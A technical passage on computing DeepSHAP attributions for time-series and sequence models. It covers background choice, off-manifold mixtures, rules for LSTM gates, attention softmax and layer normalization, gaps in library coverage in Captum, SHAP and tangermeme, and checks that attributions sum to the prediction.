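Choosing a class for the background samples carries the same risk. Comparing a fraudulent account with honest ones shows what sets it apart from normal customers, while comparing it with other frauds shows what is unusual about this fraud. In the second case, the attributions may sum to almost zero because the model's outputs are high for all the accounts.

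By default, tangermeme's *deep_lift_shap*, an implementation of DeepSHAP for sequence models, compares each DNA sequence with 20 dinucleotide shuffles of itself. These rearrange the letters but keep the count of each pair of neighbouring letters. This is meant to remove signals such as a protein's binding pattern while preserving the overall composition. It works badly if the model relies on composition. If the model's output is the number of Gs and Cs, for example, every shuffle produces the same output as the original, so the attributions sum to zero. Shuffling also suits hourly measurements poorly, because they normally change gradually.

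### Sequences that never occur

Marginal Shapley values rely on inputs that mix real and background timesteps, and these mixtures can be very unrealistic. Hertel and colleagues give examples such as Monday midnight followed by Friday noon, 30 °C in winter, and sudden jumps in electricity load. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out that training may not have prepared a model to give meaningful predictions for such inputs.

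The stronger the correlation between neighbouring timesteps, the less realistic the mixtures become. Let σ be the standard deviation of heart rate across patients and ρ the correlation between one hour and the next. Then

$$\text{SD of a real hourly change} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}, \qquad \text{SD at a join} = \sigma\sqrt{2}$$

where a join is a place at which a real hour meets an hour from an unrelated patient. Changes at joins are therefore larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). With σ = 15 beats per minute and ρ = 0.95, a typical hourly change is about 5 beats and a typical change at a join is about 21. At ρ = 0.99 the factor is 10. A mixture that keeps a random half of a 48-hour record has about 24 joins, so a network that looks for sudden changes will find them everywhere.

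*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) tested the consequences by altering a function only where data are scarce. The marginal Shapley values changed, even though the function behaved as before on ordinary inputs. Restricting the calculation to realistic inputs made the values more robust but less accurate in reflecting the function's causal structure.

DeepSHAP can react differently from exact marginal Shapley values here. Suppose two neighbouring readings, a and b, are always nearly equal, and a model computes

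$$g(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 0.5)$$

On real data the second term is always zero. But at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the mixture (1, 0) produces an output of 5.5, and the exact Shapley values are 3 for a and −2 for b. DeepSHAP never runs that mixture, only the input and the baseline. The ReLU outputs zero in both runs, so it adds nothing to the attributions, and each reading gets 0.5. These are bad estimates of the Shapley values, but arguably a better description of how the model treats real sequences.

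That works only for units that stay inactive on real sequences, and only if the baselines are real sequences too. An all-zero or average baseline may be a sequence the model has never seen. Skipping the mixtures can also make attributions wrong, as in the minimum network, where DeepSHAP assigned no attribution to a reading that the output depended on.

Methods that run the model on mixtures can make those mixtures more realistic. Hertel and colleagues tried replacing the past load one day at a time with 24 consecutive values from the training data, which leaves at most six joins in a week. They also shifted the hour-of-day feature as a block. Each replacement day was smooth but didn't necessarily fit the days around it.

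Larger blocks don't always help. Zhao and colleagues built a synthetic test in which two features were noisy copies of one signal. When single cells were the players, strongly correlated copies together got roughly the value the model lost if both were removed, but they got 347 percent of it when whole features were the players. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the two games allowing different combinations of inputs, and to the fact that hiding one copy's entire history while the other remains takes the input far from real data.

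DeepSHAP works cell by cell, so its users can't choose the blocks, but they can use baselines that start at the same hour and weekday as the sequence being explained. This keeps the calendar features consistent in every mixture, but it also gives them zero attribution.

### How many samples are enough

The documentation of DeepExplainer, the version of DeepSHAP in the SHAP library, says that 100 background samples give a good estimate and 1,000 a very good one. Using the whole training set would take unreasonably long, since the computation grows in proportion to the number of samples. The advice is based on the standard error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N samples. The documentation mistakenly calls this the variance, which shrinks as 1/N. If the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is about 0.03 with 100 samples and 0.01 with 1,000.

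These recommendations concern the expected output, which is the starting point for the attributions. They don't cover the precision of each attribution or the choice of population. A thousand samples from the general population will give a precise expected output for that population, but the doctor of a 74-year-old man may want to compare him with a different group.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured how much the attributions vary between random backgrounds of the same size. They used DeepExplainer on a small network that predicts deaths in intensive care from single values such as age and heart rate, and drew 100 backgrounds of each size. The variance of the attribution to age, summed over patients, fell from 153 with 100 samples per background to 11 with 1,000. This is a factor of almost 14, compared with the 10 expected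 from the 1/N rule. For heart rate, the factor was about 5.

The ranking of features was less stable. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters and compared the rankings from different backgrounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on which features belonged in each quarter was 0.868 with 100 background samples and 0.924 with 1,000. Agreement on the order within quarters rose from 0.432 to only 0.644. Features in the middle of the ranking were the least stable. Rankings of timesteps may well be less stable still, because neighbouring timesteps often have similar attributions and could easily swap places.

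*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) tested ten background sets on one test sequence from each of four datasets. KernelSHAP's attributions changed the most, while methods that score windows or groups of cells were generally steadier. This test covered only four sequences, and some of KernelSHAP's variation may be sampling noise, which DeepSHAP doesn't have.

### Choosing a background by its predictions

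Le Nguyen and Ifrim propose choosing a background whose average prediction matches the value the user wants to compare against. For regression, the user picks this reference value, r, and can draw training samples whose predictions are close to it. For two-class problems, they set the reference at the decision boundary, a probability of 0.5.

TSHAP itself slides a window along the series and treats the inside and the outside of the window as two players. This makes the exact Shapley value of a window w cheap to compute:

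$$\phi(w) = \tfrac12\big[f(x) - f(x_{\bar w};\, b_w) + f(x_w;\, b_{\bar w}) - f(b)\big]$$

Here $x_w$ is the part of the series inside the window and $x_{\bar w}$ is the part outside. Each window's score is divided by the window's length, and each timestep gets the average of these scaled scores over the windows that contain it.

To compare backgrounds, Le Nguyen and Ifrim generated 30 training and 30 test series of 200 timesteps, each with two bursts of sine waves. They hand-coded a model that counts the cycles and labels a series positive if the two frequencies add up to more than 60. They compared TSHAP's attributions with the ones they considered correct using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of attributions are proportional.

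| Background | Average probability of the predicted class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Mean of the two class averages | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Average training series | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| All training series | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| One series at the threshold | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The single series at the 0.5 threshold did as well as the whole training set in about a hundredth of the time. But closeness to the threshold can't fully explain the scores, because two backgrounds that both had a probability of 1.00 scored −0.17 and 0.65.

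The scoring also favours the threshold series. The "correct" attribution for a timestep in a burst is the burst's frequency minus 30, so a burst of frequency 20 counts as −10. This assumes a comparison with the threshold series, whose bursts both have frequency 30. Compared with silence, that burst brings the total closer to 60, so a positive attribution would be reasonable. In the regression version with r = 0, the correct attribution is the frequency itself, and the all-zero background scores 0.92. The experiment therefore shows that the background has to match the question, but it doesn't show that 0.5 is the right reference for every classifier. If a bank's model flags one account in a hundred, "Why is this account riskier than usual?" is a sensible question, and a background that averages 0.5 would be the wrong reference for it.

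Le Nguyen and Ifrim also tested TSHAP on five real datasets (Coffee, Wine, BirdChicken, ECG200 and Chinatown) with a trained classifier. They used the training data as the background throughout because no single-series option met their condition. These results therefore don't show how much the choice of background matters on real data. They measured faithfulness by setting the highest-ranked tenth of the timesteps to zero, even though they had argued that zeros can carry information.

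In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared backgrounds on real data, using five datasets and four kinds of trained classifier. They estimated Shapley values for segments by sampling. All-zero and average backgrounds usually scored about the same. Where they differed, the average was mostly better, but for one classifier on a dataset of hand movements, the average scored better on one measure and zeros on another. In preliminary tests, a background of several randomly chosen training series was only marginally better than either and took much longer to compute.

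These small differences don't necessarily conflict with the large ones in the synthetic test. Papadeas and colleagues scored attributions by replacing highly ranked timesteps and observing how the prediction changed, and two backgrounds can produce similar rankings even when a given timestep's attribution differs in size or sign between them. Neither study used DeepSHAP, and Le Nguyen and Ifrim's hand-written model has no layers for DeepSHAP to pass multipliers through.

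## Recurrent, attention and normalization layers

The Rescale rule attributes the whole change in an activation function's output to its single input. When two quantities are multiplied, there is no equally obvious way to divide the change between them, because both may differ between the baseline run and the real run. Recurrent layers contain such products at every timestep, and attention layers multiply matrices that depend on the input. In softmax and layer normalization, each output depends on all the inputs.

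### Products in an LSTM

An LSTM carries a memory c from one timestep to the next. At timestep t it computes

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate i sets how much of the new content g to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory to pass on as the layer's output h. Each gate is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the current input and the previous output, so linear rules and Rescale cover it. They don't cover the three products per timestep in which both factors depend on the sequence.

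Take one such product, y = gv, where g is now any gate and v the value it multiplies. A superscript 0 marks the baseline run. If the gate changes first, it changes y by (g − g⁰)v⁰. If it changes second, it changes y by (g − g⁰)v. Averaging over the two orders, and doing the same for the value, gives

$$C_g = (g - g^0)\,\frac{v + v^0}{2}, \qquad C_v = (v - v^0)\,\frac{g + g^0}{2}$$

Suppose the gate rises from 0.5 to 1 and the value from 0 to 2, so the product rises from 0 to 2. The gate's attribution is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the value's is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. These are the exact Shapley values for this product.

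Ordinary gradients would get the total wrong. At the real sequence, the slopes are 2 for the gate and 1 for the value, so the contributions are 1 and 2, for a total of 3. At the baseline, the slopes are 0 and 0.5, and the total is 1. The symmetric rule averages these two answers.

Captum and the SHAP library's TensorFlow code (*deep_tf.py* on GitHub, copy from June 2024) both use the symmetric rule for products, but they differ when a factor has the same value in both runs. Suppose the gate is 0.5 + 0.25a − 0.25b, and the readings a and b both rise from 0 to 1 while v rises from 0 to 2. The gate stays at 0.5 because the effects of a and b cancel. Their exact Shapley values are 0.25 and −0.25, which come from using the average value of v as the gate's multiplier. Captum instead uses the slope at the real sequence, which gives 0.5 and −0.5. The TensorFlow code sets the multiplier to zero, so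 both attributions are zero. All three answers have the same total, so they can't be distinguished by checking additivity.

As in the chain of ReLU units, treating the result so far as one player causes errors over many timesteps, even though the rule is exact for each product. Suppose an LSTM's memory starts at 0 in the baseline run and 1 in the real run. It then passes through ten forget gates, each 0.5 in the baseline run and 0.9 in the real one, and nothing new enters. The final memory is 0 in the baseline run and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 in the real one. Applying the product rule ten times gives a very uneven division:

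| Factor | Product rule, step by step | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting memory | 0.028 | 0.071 |
| First forget gate | 0.008 | 0.028 |
| Last forget gate | 0.077 | 0.028 |

The ten gates have the same role, yet the last one gets almost ten times as much credit as the first. If the gates had the same values in both runs, the starting memory would correctly get the whole 0.349. So the skew toward recent timesteps depends on how much the gates differ between the sequence and the baselines. It can be small for an LSTM whose gates barely change with the input.

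### Built-in and custom recurrent layers

These rules work only if the library can access the products and the gates. According to Captum's documentation, it cannot currently access the sigmoid and tanh functions inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM, GRU and simple recurrent layers. Captum then uses ordinary gradients at the real sequence instead of the rules. In the example with ten forget gates, this would attribute 0.349 to the starting memory and 0.155 to each gate. These attributions add up to about 1.90, although the change they should account for is 0.349.

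Captum's suggested workaround is to write a custom recurrent cell with the gates as separate operations. A recurrent cell normally reuses its parts at every timestep, but Captum raises an error if the network uses the same activation module more than once. Calling PyTorch's sigmoid and tanh as functions avoids the error, because Captum now stores the inputs and outputs of each function call separately. According to comments in its code, Captum's DeepLIFT support historically covered only modules, so an older version would have used ordinary gradients for the gate products even in a custom cell.

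Captum's results also depend on the order of an array's dimensions. Captum puts the baselines after the real sequences along the first dimension and later splits the array in half to compare them, but many PyTorch sequence layers use that dimension for time by default. If a model applies a ReLU to a 48-hour record in that layout, the code raises no error, because 48 is even, and treats hours 25 to 48 as the baseline for hours 1 to 24.

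The code can also process weights as if they were data. Explaining one sequence against 32 baselines produces a stack of 64 rows. If a custom cell has 64 hidden units and multiplies them by its weights with PyTorch's `mm` function, the weight matrix also has 64 rows. Captum then averages the top and bottom halves of that matrix as though they were real and baseline values. Using a standard linear layer or a different number of baselines avoids this. Both problems are deductions from the code, not failures that users have reported.

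With TensorFlow, a maintainer found that every attribution came out as zero in GitHub's *WIP*, a draft fix for recurrent layers in DeepExplainer. TensorFlow wrapped the LSTM's operations in a single call, so the code could not apply its rules to them. The maintainer called the issue longstanding and could not say when it would be solved. The fix was still unfinished in June 2024.

### One attention head

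Attention lets a model combine information from different timesteps directly, without passing it through all the timesteps in between. It is the main component of a transformer. One attention head computes three vectors for each timestep, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the timestep's features by three weight matrices. With these vectors as the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, the head's output is

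$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of a key. Each entry of QKᵀ is a score for how well one timestep's query matches another's key. The softmax turns a timestep's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head uses these weights to average the values.

A timestep can affect the output through its query, its key and its value, so DeepLIFT has to pass credit back along all three routes. The first and last steps are matrix multiplications in which both matrices depend on the input. For Y = AB, Captum uses the matrix version of the product rule:

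$$\Delta Y = \Delta A\,\frac{B + B^0}{2} + \frac{A + A^0}{2}\,\Delta B$$

The first term is A's contribution and the second is B's. Each entry of Y is a sum of products, and the rule gives the two orders equal weight in each product. It doesn't divide by a change, so it still works when a factor stays the same.

Softmax is harder because raising one timestep's score lowers the other timesteps' weights. Suppose the scores for two timesteps are (0, 0) in the baseline run and (ln 3, 0) in the real one. The weights then go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25). The second score is the same in both runs, so the 0.25 drop in the second weight comes entirely from the first score.

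An elementwise rule treats softmax like an ordinary activation function and links each weight only to the score in the same position. If only the first score changes, the second score's contribution is zero, and the first score gets no credit for the change in the second weight. Captum applies this rule when a programmer uses PyTorch's softmax module.

Breaking softmax into its steps gives the right answer. The exponentials go from (1, 1) to (3, 1), so their sum goes from 2 to 4. The second weight is the second exponential divided by the sum, so it goes from 1/2 to 1/4. The second exponential stays at 1 and the sum changes only because of the first exponential, so the first score gets the full −0.25.

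This rule is still approximate when several scores change. If both scores rise from 0 to ln 3, the weights stay at 0.5, and the exact Shapley values for the first weight are 0.25 and −0.25. The stepwise rule gives 1/3 and −1/3 because it treats the first exponential and the sum as separate players, although the sum contains that exponential. In one of its evaluations, it divides the new exponential, 3, by the baseline sum, 2, which gives a weight of 3/2, although attention weights cannot exceed 1.

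### The step that prevents overflow

Exponentials of large numbers overflow, so software usually subtracts the largest score from all the scores before exponentiating, which does not change the weights. But Captum's rule for the softmax function subtracts a separate maximum in each run, which can misassign credit.

In the example, the real scores become (0, −ln 3) and the baseline scores remain (0, 0). The first shifted score now equals its baseline and the second is below its baseline, so the second receives all of the −0.25. A final step converts credit for the shifted scores back to the original ones by scaling each multiplier by the shifted change divided by the original change. For the first score that ratio is 0/ln 3, so its attribution is zero. The second score's original change was zero, so its attribution is also zero, and the −0.25 is lost.

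The TensorFlow copy on GitHub contains the same step. The code subtracts the maximum, although a comment above it says that it avoids this because it might spoil the attributions.

The loss changes the attributions for a whole attention head. Suppose the value at timestep 1 rises from 0 to 8 while the value at timestep 2 stays at 2, with the same scores as before. The head's output for this query rises from 1 to 6.5. Timestep 1 accounts for the whole change of 5.5, with 5 coming through its value and 0.5 through its score.

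| Treatment of the head | Through the value | Through the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax in steps, no maximum subtracted | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Elementwise softmax (Captum's module rule) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Softmax in steps, maximum subtracted (Captum's function rule) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ordinary gradients at the real sequence | 6 | 1.24 | 7.24 |

These figures come from working through the published code by hand, not from running it on a trained model.

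The problem is harder to notice if the second score rises to 0.001 instead of staying at exactly 0. The final step then loses nothing and the total is correct, because it attributes the second weight's entire fall of 0.25 to the second score, even though that score barely moved. The multiplier is about −250, which is the contribution of −0.25 divided by the change of 0.001. If one reading raised the score by 1 and another lowered it by 0.999, their attributions are about −250 and +250.

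The largest score is rarely the same in both runs, and whenever it differs, subtracting it moves credit between scores. Subtracting the same number from the scores in both runs would avoid this error and still prevent most overflows.

Attention masks can also cause problems. Forecasting models often hide later timesteps by adding −∞ to their attention scores. Captum's code then subtracts −∞ from −∞, and the undefined result can spread to the queries and keys of visible timesteps. Using a large negative number such as −10⁹ instead of −∞ avoids this. If a user passes the mask to Captum as an extra argument, the baseline run uses the real sequence's mask, so timesteps missing from the real sequence are also hidden in a full-length baseline.

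### Layer normalization

Layer normalization keeps a network's internal values on a similar scale. For the vector of hidden values a at one timestep, it computes

$$\text{LN}(a)_i = \alpha_i\,\frac{a_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \delta_i$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the values in a, and α and δ are fixed after training. Batch normalization has a similar formula, but at prediction time it uses averages stored during training. It is therefore linear, and ordinary gradients are exact. Layer normalization computes μ and σ from the values it is normalizing, so every hidden value affects every output.

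Captum had no rule for PyTorch's layer normalization in June 2026, so it used ordinary gradients there. This can fail badly, even in a layer with two hidden values. Suppose α is 1, δ is 0, and the hidden values go from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The first output goes from −1 to 1, and the exact Shapley value of each hidden value is 1. But near (1, 0), small changes to either hidden value leave the output at 1, apart from a tiny effect of the constant that prevents division by zero, so the gradients and both attributions are almost zero.

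The effect is less extreme in wider normalization layers, but it occurs for the same reason. Doubling all the hidden values doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero in that direction. If the baseline input to a layer of any width is all zeros, the contributions computed with the ordinary gradient sum to zero, however much the output differs from the baseline output.

Transformers usually normalize each timestep separately, so normalization does not itself move credit between timesteps. It can still distort comparisons between them, because a timestep whose hidden values changed mainly in scale loses more of its credit.

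A programmer can avoid the gap by writing the normalization as separate steps. Subtracting the mean is linear, and Captum has rules for squares, reciprocal square roots and products. In the two-value example, these rules give each hidden value an attribution of 1, which is exact. A version that takes a square root and then divides would still have a gap at the square root, which has no rule.

### Which operations the libraries cover

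No library replaces the gradient of every operation, which tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* describes as an implementation issue.

| Operation | Captum, June 2026 | SHAP's TensorFlow code, June 2024 copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid and tanh | Rescale | Rescale |
| Elementwise product and division | Symmetric rule | Symmetric rule |
| Product of two varying matrices | Averaging rule | Faulty rule |
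| Softmax | Elementwise for the module, stepwise for the function | Stepwise |
| GELU, a common activation in transformers | Rescale | Not listed |
| Layer normalization | None as a single layer | Rules for its parts |
| Fused attention | None | Not listed |
| Embedding lookup | None, but attribution to its output is possible | Special rule |

The TensorFlow code handles matrix products with the calculation it uses for elementwise products, dividing the product's contributions by the changes in one of the matrices, entry by entry. But each entry of a matrix product depends on a whole row of one matrix and a whole column of the other, so matching entries by position is wrong, and often the shapes don't match. This problem doesn't arise in a normal linear layer, where only one matrix varies and the code uses the ordinary gradient, but it does in an attention head, where both vary.

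Fused attention, which PyTorch offers as scaled dot-product attention, performs scoring, softmax and averaging in a single optimized operation. Captum had no rule for this operation and used ordinary gradients instead, as in the last row of the attention table above. When the head is written as separate steps, Captum can apply its rules, but only to operations it supports. Its matrix rule covers PyTorch's `matmul`, `mm` and `bmm` functions but not `einsum`, another common way to write the same product.

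The TensorFlow code can fail more visibly, by stopping with an error when it reaches an operation that isn't on its list. In TensorFlow's default mode, the code looks up each operation's gradient under a new name, which exists only for listed operations. The list may have grown since that copy. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.52.0 to 28 May 2026, almost two years later.

SHAP's PyTorch version attaches its rules to layer types, so it leaves out operations written as function calls, such as the gate products in a custom LSTM. Its list of layers has grown piecemeal. For example, an October 2025 release added support for Flatten, which only rearranges numbers (SourceForge, 2025). The package description on PyPI says that SHAP uses Shapley equations for softmax, products and divisions, but it also calls the PyTorch support preliminary. A reader who misses that caveat could easily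 assume that these equations apply to a PyTorch transformer.

### Embeddings and positions

Many sequences consist of categories, such as words or types of bank transaction. A network stores a vector, called an embedding, for each category and looks it up by an integer code. The difference between code 7 and code 3 has no numerical meaning, and PyTorch can't compute gradients for integers. The usual solution is to attribute the prediction to the embedding's components and add up those attributions for each timestep.

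Suppose a transaction has the embedding (0.2, 0.9), the baseline transaction has (0.5, 0.1), and the multipliers are 1 and 2. The components contribute −0.3 and 1.6, so the timestep's attribution is their sum, 1.3. The sum is easier to interpret than the components because a single embedding dimension rarely has a meaning users would recognize.

The TensorFlow code reaches the same result from the integer codes. With codes 7 and 3, it divides the 1.3 by their difference of 4 to get a multiplier of 0.325, then multiplies by 4 again, so the arbitrary codes cancel out. In PyTorch, SHAP accepts a model and one of its layers, and returns attributions for that layer's input. To explain embeddings, a user has to name the layer that receives them, because naming the embedding layer would select the integer codes. Captum has separate versions of DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP for attributing to a layer.

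Attention does not itself account for the order of its inputs, so a transformer needs a separate source of position information. *Revisiting LRP*, by Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), distinguishes models that add a position vector to each embedding at the input from those that add position information inside every attention layer. Rotary encoding, an example of the second approach, rotates each query and key through an angle that depends on its position.

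DeepSHAP normally gives position vectors zero attribution, because each position has the same vector in the input and reference runs. The rotations in rotary position embeddings are also the same in both runs. They are linear, so they need no new rule, but they affect the multipliers for the queries and keys.

Suppose a forecasting model's attention always puts a weight of 0.9 on the last timestep because of its position. DeepSHAP then gives the last reading an attribution of 0.9 times the change in its value. This correctly describes the effect of replacing the reading, but does not show that the reading matters because it comes last. A background of shuffled sequences would change which reading is in each position, but the position vectors would still get zero attribution.

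### Rules designed for attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also passes scores backward through a network, but most versions have no baseline. It starts from the output itself and, at each layer, divides the score among that layer's inputs according to their sizes. Its counterpart to additivity is conservation, meaning that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Researchers have already designed LRP rules for attention and layer normalization, two of the places where DeepSHAP libraries have gaps.

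Because LRP divides values rather than changes, it has to give a position vector a share. If one component of an embedding is 3 and the position vector adds 2, LRP gives the embedding 3/5 of the relevance that reaches their sum and the position 2/5. Bakish and colleagues point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignored the position's share, and prove that this breaks conservation when position enters at the input. For rotary encoding, they assign relevance to the rotation in each layer by taking half of the rotated query's relevance and half of the rotated key's.

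They report that the position scores alone sometimes beat the best existing methods. But their final score for a token adds up only the positive contributions, so the published scores need not add up to the total, even though the rules conserve it. LRP scores also divide up the model's output itself, whereas DeepSHAP attributions divide up the difference between that output and the background average. If a risk model's output is 0.8 and the background average is 0.7, LRP divides up 0.8 and DeepSHAP divides up 0.1.

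Contextual Decomposition is closer to DeepSHAP in its use of Shapley values. It splits every hidden value in an LSTM into a part β that comes from a chosen token or phrase and a part γ that comes from everything else. For the activation in a gate, it approximates the Shapley values of these parts and of the bias, which DeepLIFT gives no credit. Unlike DeepLIFT, it needs a separate pass for each token it explains.

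In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) extend the method to attention with a simple rule for softmax:

$$\beta' = \text{softmax}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \text{softmax}(\beta + \gamma) - \text{softmax}(\beta)$$

This rule considers only the order in which the phrase comes first. It also credits the phrase with weights that would exist without it. If the phrase contributes nothing to two scores, β is (0, 0) but β′ is still (0.5, 0.5). If it contributes the whole of (ln 3, 0), it gets +0.25 for the second weight, although it reduced that weight from 0.5 to 0.25. The stepwise rule gave −0.25 for the same case. Kersten and colleagues treat layer normalization similarly but subtract the fixed term δ from the phrase's part, so a phrase that contributes nothing gets no credit.

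## Checking that the attributions add up to the prediction

When a library has no rule for an operation, it usually falls back on the ordinary gradient and returns attributions that look normal. Adding them up is a quick way to catch this. The attributions against one baseline should sum to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. If they don't, the calculation went wrong.

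### Measuring the gap

The check has five steps:

1. Choose the single number to explain, such as one class's value before the softmax.
2. Compute the attributions for one input x against one baseline r.
3. Add them up over all cells.
4. Run the unmodified model on x and on r, and take the difference between the outputs.
5. Subtract this difference from the sum.

The result is the convergence delta, or gap:

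$$\delta_r = \sum_i \phi_i^{(r)} - \big[f(x) - f(r)\big]$$

Whether a gap matters depends on the size of the output difference. A gap of 0.01 is trivial if the output rose by 5, but it is half of the change if the output rose by 0.02. In the previous section's attention head, the output rose by 5.5. Captum's two softmax rules left gaps of 0.5 and −0.5, each 9 percent of that rise, and ordinary gradients left a gap of 1.74, or 32 percent. If the output difference is close to zero, it is better to compare the gap with the total size of the attributions.

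Each baseline needs its own check, because gaps of 0.3 and −0.3 against two baselines average to zero. Averaging the multipliers can also create a gap where there is none. In the earlier example of ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2, baselines of 0 and 2 give multipliers of 0.5 and 1, and both sets of attributions add up exactly. But someone who has only the average multiplier, 0.75, would calculate an attribution of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 against the baseline of 0, where the output changes by 1.

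The output in step 4 must be on the scale that the attributions explain. DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, which documents a commercial machine-learning platform, gives the formula for classifiers explained in log-odds. If a probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the log-odds rise by 2.2, so correct attributions would seem to fail the check if the user compared their sum with 0.4, the rise in probability. DataRobot also warns about adjustments made outside the explained part of the model, such as a limit that keeps forecasts from going negative.

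Leaving the model in training mode can also cause a gap, because dropout would switch off random units and make the output in step 4 differ from the one the attributions explain.

### What SHAP and Captum report

The SHAP library runs this check by default through the `check_additivity` setting. SHAP's documentation states additivity only for the average over the background set, so the check can miss gaps for individual baselines that cancel out in the average. The documentation does not give the check's tolerance.

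Captum reports the gap only if the user sets `return_convergence_delta`. DeepLiftShap then returns one gap for every pair of input and baseline, so 5 sequences and 100 baselines give 500 gaps. The user has to decide which are too large. Judging by its code, Captum calculates the gap from the numbers it returns. With `multiply_by_inputs=False`, those are multipliers instead of attributions, so the gap is meaningless.

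An attention mask of −∞ can produce undefined attributions, which need a separate test. In most programming languages, the comparison "gap > 0.01" is false when the gap is undefined, so a script that checks only for large gaps would miss them.

### A DNA model with one missing rule

Tangermeme's demonstration computes attributions for BPNet, a convolutional network trained to predict where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. The network reads 2,114 letters and outputs both the total signal that a binding experiment would measure, on a log scale, and a profile of how that signal spreads over 1,000 positions. The test sequence is random except for AGATAAG in the middle, a pattern that GATA2 binds strongly. The baselines are 20 shuffled copies of this sequence.

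| Calculation | Gaps over the 20 baselines |
|---|---|
| Total signal | 0 to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Profile, with no rule for a custom step | 0.66 to 1.40 |
| Profile, after registering the step | 0 to 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total signal, Captum with post-processing | −2.27 to −3.78 |

Every nonlinear operation behind the total signal has a rule, and tangermeme and Captum gave the same attributions for it.

The profile first has to become a single number, so a custom step multiplies the value at each position by its softmax probability and adds the products. tangermeme had no rule for this step, so it treated the step as linear, printed a warning that the attributions did not add up to the prediction, and returned them anyway. Captum returned the same attributions without a warning. Captum's current code has a rule for products of this kind, so it may no longer fail on this model.

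The first attempt to register the step with tangermeme applied the library's general rule, Rescale, to the whole wrapper around the model. This stopped with an error because Rescale works element by element and so needs equal numbers of inputs and outputs. The second attempt worked because it registered only the multiplication and left out the addition, which is linear. Most gaps then fell to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

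The faulty attributions looked plausible because they highlighted the same AGATAAG pattern as the corrected ones, only with much larger values. The demonstration then used a weaker pattern, GATAA without its neighbouring letters. The faulty attributions, with gaps of 0.61 to 1.06, still highlighted it, but the corrected ones did not. The model's predicted profile for that sequence has at most a small bump, so the faulty plot would have suggested binding that the model barely predicts.

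Captum's gaps of −2.27 to −3.78 came from correct attributions. DNA enters the network as four numbers per position, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. Changing a letter therefore changes two numbers, and users often convert the multipliers to allow for this. The converted values don't have to sum to the output difference, but Captum calculated the gap after the conversion. Without the conversion, no gap exceeded 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. Captum's documentation notes that the gap is not guaranteed to be valid with a custom function, and tangermeme avoids the problem by checking before the conversion. Taking absolute values or clipping negative attributions also changes the sum, so the check has to come before those steps too.

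### Rounding errors and missing rules

Even correct attributions rarely add up exactly, because computers round numbers. On a graphics processor, the gaps for the total signal rose to between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 9 × 10⁻⁵, with no systematic change in the attributions. Double precision, which stores more digits, cut the gaps to less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Switching to double precision is therefore a useful test, because it would not shrink a gap caused by a missing rule.

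Tangermeme's rule of thumb is that missing rules cause gaps above 0.01 and rounding causes gaps of 0.001 or less. The tests for innsight, an R package that includes DeepSHAP, are stricter. In the R Project's *test DeepSHAP* (2023), the mean squared gap must be below 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.0001.

Fixed thresholds like these suit outputs of around 1. Single-precision numbers near 100,000 are about 0.008 apart, so the attributions for a forecast of 100,000 sales could fail a threshold of 0.01 through rounding alone.

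If the gap is real, the user can look for the operation that causes it by attributing to intermediate layers, which both libraries allow. The contributions at any layer should also sum to the output difference if every later operation has an additive rule. The user can check layers one at a time, starting near the output and working backward. The first layer where the sum fails is just before the faulty operation.

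### A transformer that failed the check

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Iannone and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network to forecast the next-day volatility of S&P 500 stocks from the previous 100 days. They trained each kind with three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights. Most of the forecasts were about equally accurate, and they used attributions to check whether the networks relied on different days.

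DeepSHAP worked for the paper's fully connected and convolutional networks. For the transformer, the attributions did not add up to the predictions, and the software warned of an unsupported layer. The paper doesn't identify the layer or report the size of the gap between the attributions and the predictions. Layer normalization and fused attention are plausible causes, since both lack rules.

Cortesi and colleagues switched to KernelSHAP for all the transformers, so that no comparison between optimizers mixed two attribution methods. They used 15 weighted centroids (cluster centres) of the training data as the background. For each of 200 test observations, they sampled 2,048 coalitions (sets of days that keep their real values). This takes about 6 million combinations of observation, coalition and centroid per network, whereas DeepSHAP would need only 3,000 pairs of observation and baseline.

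The KernelSHAP attributions added up almost exactly, but Cortesi and colleagues point out that the estimator partly enforces this, so they also checked whether the results were stable. For each network, they averaged the absolute attributions for each day and normalized the averages into a profile. They then repeated the calculation with new random coalitions, and again with 4,096 coalitions, and summed the absolute differences between the profiles.

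| Optimizer | Difference with new random coalitions | Difference with 4,096 coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0132 | 0.0340 |
| Muon | 0.0086 | 0.0146 |
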